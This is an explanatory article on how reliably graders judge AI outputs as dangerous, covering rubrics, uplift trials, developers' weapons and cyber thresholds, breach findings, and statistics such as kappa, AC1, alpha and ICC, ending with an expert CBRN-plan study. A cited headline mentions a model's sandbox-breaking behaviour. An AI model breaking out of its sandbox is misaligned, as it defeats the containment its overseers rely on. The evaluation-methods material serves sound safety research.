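# Inter-rater reliability of judgments that an AI output is dangerous

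## What is a grader deciding when an AI output is called dangerous?

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different graders agree when they judge the same thing. Psychologists study it in diagnoses and exam boards in essay marks. In AI safety, graders judge whether an AI model's output would really help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. AI companies and government testing institutes collect these judgments before a model is released, and the scores are used in arguments over whether the model is too dangerous to release without extra protection.

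A grader is an expert, a paid member of the public or another AI model that scores an output. A rubric is the written criteria and scale that graders apply. A red line is a limit on AI capability or behaviour that a law, an agreement or a developer's own policy forbids crossing, and a breach finding is a formal conclusion that a model has crossed one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes another line from that pledge: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." When the threshold concerns weapons, the assessment often starts with someone reading a text and deciding how bad it is.

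### Four questions under one word

Suppose baking bread at altitude were a forbidden subject, and a user asks an AI model how to stop loaves collapsing in a kitchen 2,500 metres above sea level. The model gives a long answer that recommends less yeast, more water, a shorter rise and a cooler oven, and ends by advising the user to bake "once the dough feels right". A grader asked to rate how harmful this answer is could have any of four questions in mind.

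- Did the model comply? Yes, fully. It did not refuse, and it kept to the subject.
- Is the content correct? Mostly. Bakers at altitude do cut the yeast and add water, but they usually turn the oven up.
- Could a novice act on it? Hardly. The answer has no quantities or times, and a person who has never baked does not know what dough should feel like.
- Does it add anything to public sources? No. An ordinary guide to high-altitude baking has all of it, with quantities and the right oven setting.

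Two careful graders can disagree about the same output if one considers whether the AI complied with the request and marks it harmful, while the other considers whether the information is already public and marks it harmless. Longer training would make them agree only if it told them which question to answer.

Published rubrics mix the four in different proportions. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025), a paper on language model safety, has graders record refusal as 0 or 1 and then score helpfulness and harmfulness separately from 1 to 5. The harmfulness score measures how much actionable information the output contains, from none at 1, through "missing critical steps" at 3, to complete step-by-step instructions at 5. Warnings and disclaimers do not lower the score. The scale also does not distinguish correct instructions from incorrect ones if both are complete.

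Graders using the rubric for AI answers about mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) instead score how severe the harm would be if the user followed the answer, and then how likely the user is to act on it. Hedging does count here, because a harmful suggestion that is optional and clearly hedged gets a likelihood of 21 to 50%, while a direct, urgent instruction gets more than 80%. The scale is also reversed, with 5 as the safest score, so a 5 from one team means the opposite of a 5 from the other.

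Sometimes researchers fold several answers into one figure. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) starts from the observation that a response can sound cautious and still contain useful harmful detail, so its judge, an AI model, scores refusal, specificity and convincingness. For one experiment the paper combines them as

H = (1 − f)(s + c) / 10

where f is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. Any refusal therefore scores zero. If s and c each run up to 5, a vague but confident answer (s = 2, c = 4) and a detailed but clumsy one (s = 4, c = 2) both come out at 0.6, though they would be of very different use to a reader. Correctness does not enter the formula, and neither does what the reader could have found elsewhere. The cut-off matters as well. The paper tested two levels of specificity as the line for "actionable", and the method under study did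 better overall at the main line without doing better at every level of detail.

The question about public sources is the hardest to answer from the output alone, because the grader must know what is available elsewhere. It measures what is usually called uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with other available tools such as internet search. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's danger thresholds, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising whenever a stronger model is released, but it also means that a grader must remember or imagine what a determined amateur could have found in 2021.

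Evaluators can measure uplift by experiment or ask graders to estimate it, and Anthropic has done both. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts scored the plans on a detailed rubric, and the group with the newest Claude models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders instead estimated how long the submitted work would have taken without the model. Their estimate was 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, according to the system card (the developer's published test report) as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The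 15 days are an expert guess, because no grader watched anyone do the work without the model.

### Experts, crowd workers and model-based judges

Only experts can reliably judge whether technical content is correct, which is why Anthropic used them to grade its plans. They are also few, expensive and slow. Crowd workers, recruited online and paid by the task, have no special knowledge, but researchers can afford several of them for every output. They can tell a refusal from an answer, and they may be better than experts at judging whether a novice could follow the instructions, since an expert fills in a missing step without noticing.

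A model-based judge is an AI model that scores the output of another model, or of its own kind. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of AI advice on privacy, safety and security, gives the judge only a user's question, the answer and a rubric. For each criterion, the judge returns a yes or no with an explanation of at most 20 words. Small differences in a criterion's wording can change the verdict. Only a fairly explicit answer meets a criterion that begins "States that", while a less explicit answer can meet one that begins "States or implies that".

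Automated tests are attractive mainly because they are fast. OpenAI gave more frequent releases as a reason to want "scalable" evaluations, automated tests that it can rerun for each model, with slower expert studies to check them. Some tests need no grader at the end. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the institute Epoch AI, counted the biological-risk evaluations that companies had published by June 2025. Closed questions with automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Human judgment enters those tests earlier, when somebody writes the questions and decides which answer is right.

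### Agreeing and being right

Three properties of a grading process are easy to confuse. Reproducibility is whether different graders give the same output the same verdict. Repeatability is whether the same grader gives the same output the same verdict a second time. Validity is whether the verdict is right.

In the bread example, three graders read ten AI answers about baking at altitude, and each marks the same four as good enough for a novice to use. A month later they grade the ten again and pick the same four, so reproducibility and repeatability are both perfect by any statistic of agreement. But when a novice bakes from all ten answers, one of the four approved answers gives a decent loaf, and so do two of the six rejected ones. All three graders had learned to bake at sea level, and this shared training produced both their agreement and their errors.

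Nobody can check a verdict on weapons advice by following the advice, as they could with a bread recipe, so evaluators use harmless stand-ins. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with basic biology procedures and found no sign of uplift from its model. The trial settled very little, because it had only eight participants and all of them did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

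Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on the written tests probably adds little risk, whereas one that does well may or may not add much. Sceptics point out that text cannot convey hands-on skill and that a weapons project needs laboratories and equipment. Ho and Berg give these objections some weight, but note that virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles. Laboratory trials would not settle the question either, because a trial with simple tasks and a ready-made laboratory could exaggerate uplift, and one that lasts a few weeks could miss what a patient person would achieve. A panel that judges an output dangerous is therefore partly making a forecast that no one intends to test.

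### From a score to a finding

People almost never base a decision on a single graded output. They first have to choose how to combine the scores. If four outputs score 2, 2, 2 and 5 on a five-point scale where 5 is worst, the average is 2.75, which looks mild, but a quarter of the outputs score 4 or more, and the highest score is 5. A developer who fears that one complete answer could reach someone who would misuse it would look at the highest score and ignore the average.

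The judgment also depends on a threshold. In its weapons-planning trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the level of concern as a multiple of the internet-only group's score. Ho and Berg could not interpret the published figures. The baseline was 25% and the threshold for total uplift was five times the baseline, which would mean a score of 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had published neither the range nor the rubric. Some secrecy is reasonable in a rubric about weapons, but the range of the scale is unlikely to be dangerous information, and without it an outsider cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold.

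Thresholds defined in words can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, covers Anthropic's red line for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. The earlier wording was about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The later wording requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Scores near the old line could fall well short of the new one even if no grader changed their mind.

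The last step, deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, is openly a matter of judgment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance and compiles the results in a report for its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study. It bases this decision on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

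OpenAI's finding about its GPT-6 Astra model shows how much a danger threshold leaves to human judgment. The "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Experts also led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. A computer can check whether an exploit works, which avoids much of the grading problem that weapons advice presents, but people still have to decide how many systems count as "many".

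Scores can also rise without a finding of danger. Reports that experts wrote with Mythos 5.2 never scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons line. thezvi agreed with the decision but described the method as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," and complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what higher score would have changed it.

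### Who can declare a breach

Developers mostly make these findings about their own models. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group sends recommendations to the company's leadership, which can reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, keeps both bodies but says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that it was rewriting the document in August 2026. The April 2025 definition was still in use in October, when the company placed a second model at Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). *Anthropic's updated Responsible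 Scaling Policy* describes the company's 2024 policy, which left the final word to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but in hugobowne's notes on its 2026 practice, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the process still ends with the officer's determination. Developers have also tightened safeguards without finding a breach, because they could not rule one out.

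Government institutes supply evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute and two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic itself then assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic describes its testing with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary.

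By early 2025, regulators had mostly chosen thresholds that need no grader. Raman and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and a since-rescinded American executive order both used the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which models need closer oversight. On the harder question of when a risk becomes unacceptable, a December 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice would have had developers state the conditions under which they would stop.

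As of early December 2026, no international body can declare that an AI red line has been breached. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to build a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states still had to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A UN scientific panel on AI exists to give every country the same evidence, not to rule on breaches. Agreement on anything stronger looks distant. On 25 November, a UN committee voted on a draft on AI governance to which the United States and the European Union had objected. The draft passed,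 but only 79 countries voted for it, while 57 voted against and 47 abstained (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity needs no panel of graders or rubric, but it still has a reproducibility problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, adds that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

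## How is agreement between graders measured?

A verdict that an output is dangerous is weak evidence of danger if another qualified reader would call the same output harmless. To measure how often graders disagree, researchers have two or more of them score the same outputs without conferring, then summarize their agreement as one number. Statisticians have proposed several formulas for this number, and two common ones can give 0.31 and 0.96 for the same set of verdicts.

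### Two graders and 1,000 outputs

Suppose two graders each read 1,000 outputs from an AI model and either flag an output as dangerous or leave it alone.

| | Grader 2 flags | Grader 2 does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 flags | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Grader 1 does not flag | 20 | 950 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the graders gave the same verdict, here (10 + 950) / 1,000, or 96%. Most of that agreement comes from harmless outputs that neither grader was likely to flag. If Grader 2 marked every output safe without reading it, agreement would rise to 97%.

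The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to take out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Po is the observed agreement, p1 and p2 are the shares of outputs that each grader flags, and Pe is the agreement expected if the graders flagged outputs at those rates but independently of each other. In the example, each grader flags 3%. If Grader 2 had placed 30 flags at random, about one would have landed on an output that Grader 1 also flagged, and about 941 outputs would have been flagged by neither. Pe is therefore 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.942. Observed agreement exceeds Pe by 0.018, out of a maximum possible 0.058, so kappa is about 0.31.

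Agreement on flagged outputs can be measured without a model of chance agreement. The two graders raised 60 flags in total, and 20 of these (ten from each) were on outputs that both had flagged, so agreement is 20 / 60, or 33%. When one grader flags an output, there is on average a one in three chance that the other flagged it too.

If there are still 40 disagreements, but both graders flag 480 outputs and neither flags another 480, percent agreement is still 96%. Each grader flags half the outputs, so Pe is 0.5 and kappa is (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92. Agreement on the flagged class is also 96%.

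### Why rare danger lowers kappa

The gap between 0.31 and 0.92 does not have to mean that one pair of graders is more skilled than the other. The statistician Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, worked out how kappa depends on prevalence when two graders are equally accurate on positive and negative cases and make their mistakes independently. Applied to two graders who are each right 95% of the time, his formulas give these values:

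| Share of outputs really dangerous | Percent agreement | Kappa | Share of a grader's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 3% | 90.5% | 0.33 | 37% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 16% |

The graders are equally accurate in every row. But when only 10 outputs in 1,000 are dangerous, a grader with a 5% error rate catches nine or ten of them and also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Most flags are then false alarms, and two graders who err independently rarely flag the same harmless output. A kappa of 0.14 therefore gives a fair idea of how far anyone can rely on the graders' flags, but it understates their skill.

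Medical researchers have long known about this effect. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* re-examines a data set in which two examiners gave each of 60 eyes a yes or a no. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 agreements were a joint yes. When the paper rebalanced the agreed cases to 27 yes and 26 no and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

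AI evaluators now regularly see high raw agreement alongside low kappa when a label is rare. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a paper on when models refuse questions that come with an image, compared model-based judges with each other. In two sets where the label applied to 1 to 5% of responses, raw agreement was 97 to 98% but the kappas were only 0.49 and 0.56. Kappas in the paper's six sets of harmless requests ranged from 0.65 to 0.94.

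*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a still more lopsided case, in which three expert raters labelled 200 trials. On one label, they agreed 99.0% of the time but had a kappa of 0.16. They applied that label in 99.3% of ratings. If all three raters labelled every trial, those percentages imply that they withheld the label in only four of the 600 ratings, on three trials. A kappa that depends on three trials is very weak evidence of either good or poor agreement.

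In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), two people labeled 300 model responses. They agreed 89.0% of the time on whether a response gave real help with a harmful request (kappa 0.80) and 85.2% of the time on whether the text was coherent (kappa 0.24). The paper attributes the low kappa on coherence to almost all the responses being coherent, calls kappa "uninformative" on so skewed a variable, and uses the coherence label only as a coarse screen. A low kappa on a skewed label can still reflect real disagreement between raters.

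The last decision was sensible, but the 0.24 is still informative. It implies chance agreement of about 80%, which two raters would reach if each called roughly 89% of the texts coherent. With that split and 14.8% disagreement, only about a third of the texts that one rater labeled "incoherent" would have received the same label from the other, as in the 1,000-output example.

### Does kappa mislead, or does AC1?

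Gwet's objection to kappa is that Pe treats every rating as a possible guess. He assumes that a grader guesses only on some unknown share of the outputs, by something like a coin toss, and classifies the rest with certainty. Chance agreement is then the probability that the two agree and at least one of them guessed. An agreement that involves a coin toss happens half the time, so what remains is to estimate how often graders guess. Gwet does so from how evenly the verdicts divide. People tossing coins would flag about half the outputs, so a pair who flag 3% cannot be tossing many. His coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa with a different Pe:

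AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average share of outputs that the graders flag. With q categories instead of two, Pe is the sum of pk(1 − pk) over all the categories, divided by q − 1, where pk is the average share of ratings in category k. In the 1,000-output example Pe is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) / 0.942, or about 0.96. In the balanced example AC1 and kappa are both 0.92.

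Gwet's strongest evidence against kappa is a table of ratings for 125 people. Two raters both marked 118 of them positive and never both marked anyone negative. They agreed on 94.4% of the people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was −0.03, which would mean they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. Gwet also simulated graders with a known tendency to guess. When 95% of cases had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa was 32 to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

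Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reject that comparison because Gwet's "true" reliability comes from his own model of guessing, so his coefficient would be expected to land closer to it. They also show that 2p(1 − p), which AC1 subtracts as chance agreement, is exactly the probability that two independent graders with the same flagging rate p would *disagree*, which makes it an odd choice. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the trait's prevalence moves away from 50% in either direction, while kappa falls.

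In their most damaging example, two raters agree as little as possible given how many outputs each flags. With the labels swapped, each rater flags 10 outputs in 100 and they never flag the same one. Percent agreement is 80%, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. AC1 also stays high when flags are rarer. If the two graders of the 1,000 outputs had each flagged 30 and never flagged the same one, AC1 would still be 0.94. If Grader 2 had marked every output safe without reading it, kappa would be exactly 0, but AC1 would be 0.97, higher than for the pair who both read the outputs.

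The two camps disagree partly about what counts as chance. Gwet's model treats every rating that is not a guess as correct. That might be reasonable for a clear diagnostic sign, but it is hard to accept for danger judgments, where two experts can confidently read the same rubric differently. They could disagree without either of them guessing, and even if they agreed, both could be wrong.

The dispute is also about purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a second grader would reproduce most verdicts, including the hundreds of easy ones, can use AC1, although for rare labels it adds little to percent agreement (0.958 against 0.960 in the example). *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also found AC1 very close to raw agreement in tables where the raters agreed on only one of the two categories. A breach finding, however, rests on the few outputs that somebody flagged. For that purpose,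 an AC1 of 0.96 reported alone is more misleading than a kappa of 0.31, and agreement on the flagged class is easier to interpret than either. Vach and Gerke accept AC1 as a supplement to kappa, with its own scale of interpretation. They object to researchers switching to it because it looks better, which they call "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules."

### More graders, ordered scales and missing scores

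Cohen's kappa works for two fixed graders. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended the idea to outputs that each receive the same number of ratings, not necessarily from the same people. The observed agreement, Po, becomes the share of grader pairs that agree on an output, averaged over all outputs. If two of three graders flag an output, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that output contributes 1/3 to the average. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all ratings that are flags. Kappa is still (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe). With more than two categories, Pe is the sum of the squares of each category's share of the ratings.

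Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from the graders' pooled flagging rate, while Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own rate. The difference is small, but it means Cohen's kappa can rise when the graders' rates diverge. Suppose Grader 1 flags 50 of the 1,000 outputs and Grader 2 flags only 10, all of them among Grader 1's 50. There are still 40 disagreements, Fleiss' kappa is still 0.31, and agreement on the flagged class is still 33%, but Cohen's kappa rises slightly to 0.32. None of these figures shows that one grader put the rate of dangerous outputs at 5% and the other at 1%. If the red line were 2%, that difference would matter more than any of them.

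Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, built his alpha on disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between scores given to the same output. De is the average disagreement between all pairs of scores in the pool, whichever outputs they belong to. For yes/no verdicts, a pair counts 0 if the scores match and 1 if they differ. In the worked example, Do is 0.04, De is 0.058 and alpha is 0.31, almost the same as kappa.

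Alpha is more useful when the scores are numbers or some are missing. On a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and squaring the distance between scores makes them count as 1 and 16. Alpha can also be used when outputs have different numbers of scores. Each pair of scores for an output with m scores is weighted by 1 / (m − 1), so an output scored by six people counts three times as much as one scored by two, instead of 15 times. Outputs with only one score are left out. This suits expert panels, where each of ten specialists may have time to score only a fifth of the material.

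Weighted kappa does the same job for two graders on an ordered scale. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews it along with other extensions of Cohen's kappa. Squared distances treat a disagreement between 1 and 2 as just as serious as one between 3 and 4, even if a developer counts every score of 4 or more as dangerous. Graders who regularly split between 3 and 4 can therefore have a good weighted kappa and still disagree about most of the outputs that decide the result. To catch this, evaluators can also convert the scores to yes/no verdicts at the cut-off and measure agreement on those.

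### One grader or the average of a panel

For scores on a numerical scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the outputs themselves:

ICC = Vo / (Vo + Vg + Ve)

Vo is the variance between outputs, Vg is the variance between graders in general severity, and Ve is the remaining variance, from causes such as lapses of attention or an odd reading of one answer. If Vo is 0.8, Vg is 0.4 and Ve is 0.8, the ICC is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.4, so 60% of the variance in scores comes from something other than differences between the outputs.

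Some studies leave Vg out of the denominator, which here gives 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. This version, usually called "consistency", is fine for ranking outputs, because a grader who is always one point harsher still puts them in the same order. It is wrong when outputs are judged against a fixed threshold, because one point of extra harshness can move an output across the threshold.

Averaging several graders cancels part of their individual error. With k graders, the variance from graders and lapses shrinks to (Vg + Ve) / k, and the ICC of the average becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.2 / 4) = 0.73 for a panel of four. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the general rule in 1910:

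Rk = k × R1 / (1 + (k − 1) × R1)

where R1 is the reliability of a single grader and Rk is the reliability of the average of k graders. Starting from 0.4, two graders reach 0.57, four reach 0.73 and eight reach 0.84. Thirteen fall just short of 0.9, so a panel needs 14. Going from 0.73 to 0.9 takes ten more people, which is a lot to ask where qualified weapons experts are scarce.

An ICC can therefore mislead badly without a note on whether it applies to a single grader's scores or a panel's average. A reported 0.73 might be the reliability of one expert's scores, or of the average of four experts whose individual reliability is only 0.4. The panel figure applies only if the decision uses the panel's average. If the four experts divide the outputs between them and each output gets one score, the reliability of those scores is 0.4.

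Spearman-Brown also assumes that each new grader resembles the existing ones and makes independent errors. If graders with the same training judge an unfamiliar kind of output, averaging more of them can quickly produce a high ICC, but the average will keep any error they share.

For yes/no verdicts, the ICC and kappa are nearly equal. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that the intraclass version of kappa is identical to Scott's pi, which is 0.31 in the worked example. With that value, the Spearman-Brown formula shows that about 20 graders are needed for a combined reliability of 0.9.

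| Statistic | Kind of score | Graders | Missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Yes/no or unordered categories | Two, or all pairs on a panel | Skip outputs with one score |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes/no or categories; the weighted form for ordered scales | Two | Skip outputs with one score |
| Fleiss' kappa | Yes/no or categories | Two or more, who may change between outputs | Every output needs the same number |
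| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a suitable distance between scores | Two or more | Copes with uneven numbers |
| Gwet's AC1 | Yes/no or categories; a relative, AC2, for ordered scales | Two or more | Gwet's 2008 formula needs the same number for every output |
| ICC | Numbers, or ordered scales treated as numbers | Two or more | Simple formulas need complete scores; statistical models can fill the gap |

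### How sure is the number?

A kappa from a sample of outputs is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably consistent with the data. Gwet's variance formulas for two raters give a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.47 for the kappa of 0.31. The balanced set also has 1,000 outputs and 40 disagreements, but its interval is only 0.90 to 0.94. The rare-danger kappa is more uncertain because it depends almost entirely on the 50 outputs that at least one grader flagged. Halving the width of its interval would take about 4,000 outputs. AC1 has a narrow interval for the rare-danger set, 0.94 to 0.97, but mostly because of the 950 outputs that neither grader flagged.

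The usual formulas underestimate the variance of kappa in small samples. In Gwet's simulations with 20 cases and a very common trait, the real variance was almost five times the formula's estimate, and the two came close only once there were around 100 cases. The variance formula that Fleiss published in 1971 holds only if the raters agree no better than chance, so Gwet regards it as invalid for confidence intervals.

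Safety papers often validate their grading on about 100 responses. *The Uncontrolled Variable* compared a model-based judge with human labels on 100 responses and found that the judge over-counted refusals by 4.1 points for text questions and 7.8 points for questions with images. The interval for the difference between these errors ran from −8.3 to +15.9 points, and the paper did not conclude that the two errors cancel out.

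Even a correct interval usually leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance estimation of nominal-scale inter-rater reliability with random selection of raters*, points out that the standard methods account only for chance in which items were rated. An interval of 0.16 to 0.47 therefore describes how closely these two graders would agree on other outputs, not how closely a second panel of different experts would agree.

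### The sample and the adjectives

Evaluators' choice of which outputs to double-grade can affect measured agreement as much as the graders do. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compared hospital billing records with patients' charts. The two sources disagreed about heart attacks in about 5.5% of a random sample, where the prevalence was 8.4%, and in about 12% of a restricted sample, where it was 29.8%. Kappa was still higher in the restricted sample.

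In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to judge whether responses fulfilled dangerous requests and whether they wrongly refused harmless ones. To check the judge, they labelled 80 responses themselves for the danger question and 104 for the refusal question. They chose responses to prompts on which the judge had rated two similar models differently, expecting these to be harder cases. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time on danger and 79% on refusal. Taking chance agreement to be 50%, they reported kappas of (0.91 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.82 and (0.79 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.58.

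Setting chance agreement at 50% for a yes/no question gives the G-index, which equals Cohen's kappa only if at least one grader divides the verdicts evenly. The way the sample was selected may well have ensured this. If it included both responses to each chosen prompt, the judge had called one unsafe and the other safe, so 50% is exact. The 0.82 is then a valid kappa for a hard, balanced sample, but it would not carry over to a realistic mix of outputs. If 3% of outputs were dangerous and the judge matched the human labels 91% of the time on dangerous and harmless outputs alike, kappa would be about 0.35. Agreement would probably be above 91% on easier material, so the real kappa might be higher. Either way, assuming 50% would hide the effect of rare danger, because it gives 0.92 for both the balanced worked example and the one with rare danger.

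Reports also often describe agreement with adjectives. The most popular scale comes from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called kappas of 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. A "substantial" kappa of 0.61 is not necessarily high enough for a decision on releasing a model, and the interval around the worked example's 0.31 runs from "slight" to "moderate".

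Landis and Koch designed their scale for kappa, but researchers often apply it to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same ratings, which are "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on the scale. Vach and Gerke argue that the scale should never be applied to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. On that scale, the two graders who agreed on a third of their flags would have "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

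## How often do weapons and cyber experts agree?

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe one of the largest studies so far of weapons planning with AI help in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Amazon-led team published no kappa, intraclass correlation or other coefficient of agreement between its expert graders, but it did publish the average estimates of two panels that read the same plans. On one question about biological plans, the two panels averaged 2.6% and 19.6%.

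The plans came from 527 people with at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science. Some worked with a search engine and some with an unreleased AI model. One group used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.

Sixty-seven technical and operational experts graded the results. The technical experts were scientists with a doctorate or close to one, weapons specialists, or people who had worked around reactors for decades. The operational experts had studied terrorism or organised crime, or had worked in the military, intelligence or law enforcement, typically for ten years or more. Two experts of each kind independently read each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

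For each stage of a plan, the technical experts rated accuracy and completeness from 0 to 10 and estimated the chance that the science would work. The operational experts estimated the chance that security forces would step in and the chance that the non-scientific part would succeed. All four experts then answered the same questions about the whole plan, including how likely it was to deliver the weapon and how likely it was to cause mass casualties.

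If the experts' scores differed by 3 or more points on the 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points, the team called in an adjudicator, an extra grader who helps settle disagreements. A plan's final score was the average of all its four to six ratings, so the adjudicator did not overrule anyone. Gupta and colleagues do not report the share of plans that needed an adjudicator, which would have been a rough guide to agreement.

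Even a low share would have been weak evidence that the experts agreed. Two graders who picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would land within 2 points of each other 40% of the time. If both picked at random from 3 to 7, they would land that close 76% of the time. The 30-point rule is also very loose for unlikely events. One expert could put the chance of mass casualties at 1% and another at 29%, and no adjudicator would look at the plan.

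### Noise or different expertise?

These are the panels' average estimates for plans made or revised with the model:

| Field | Question | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Weapon delivered | 11% | 23% |
| Chemical | Mass casualties | 11% | 19% |
| Biological | Weapon delivered | 7% | 25% |
| Biological | Mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological | Weapon delivered | 23% | 25% |
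| Radiological | Mass casualties | 21% | 21% |
| Nuclear | Material delivered | 8% | 14% |

Chance differences between individual experts are unlikely to explain the 17-point gap in biology. Pessimistically, each operational expert might have held one fixed opinion of biological plans, with a standard deviation of 25 points across experts. The study had 32 operational experts for all four fields. If only half of them graded biology, their average would then have a standard error of about 6 points, and the gap is nearly three times that. The technical experts' average adds little uncertainty, because a panel that averages 2.6% cannot have many members with high estimates.

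General pessimism among the operational experts does not explain the gap either, because it would raise their estimates by a similar amount in every field. The gap in the mass-casualty estimates is 8 percentage points for chemical plans, 17 for biological plans and zero for radiological plans. The operational experts' averages stay between 19% and 21% across those fields, while the technical experts' averages range from 2.6% to 21%.

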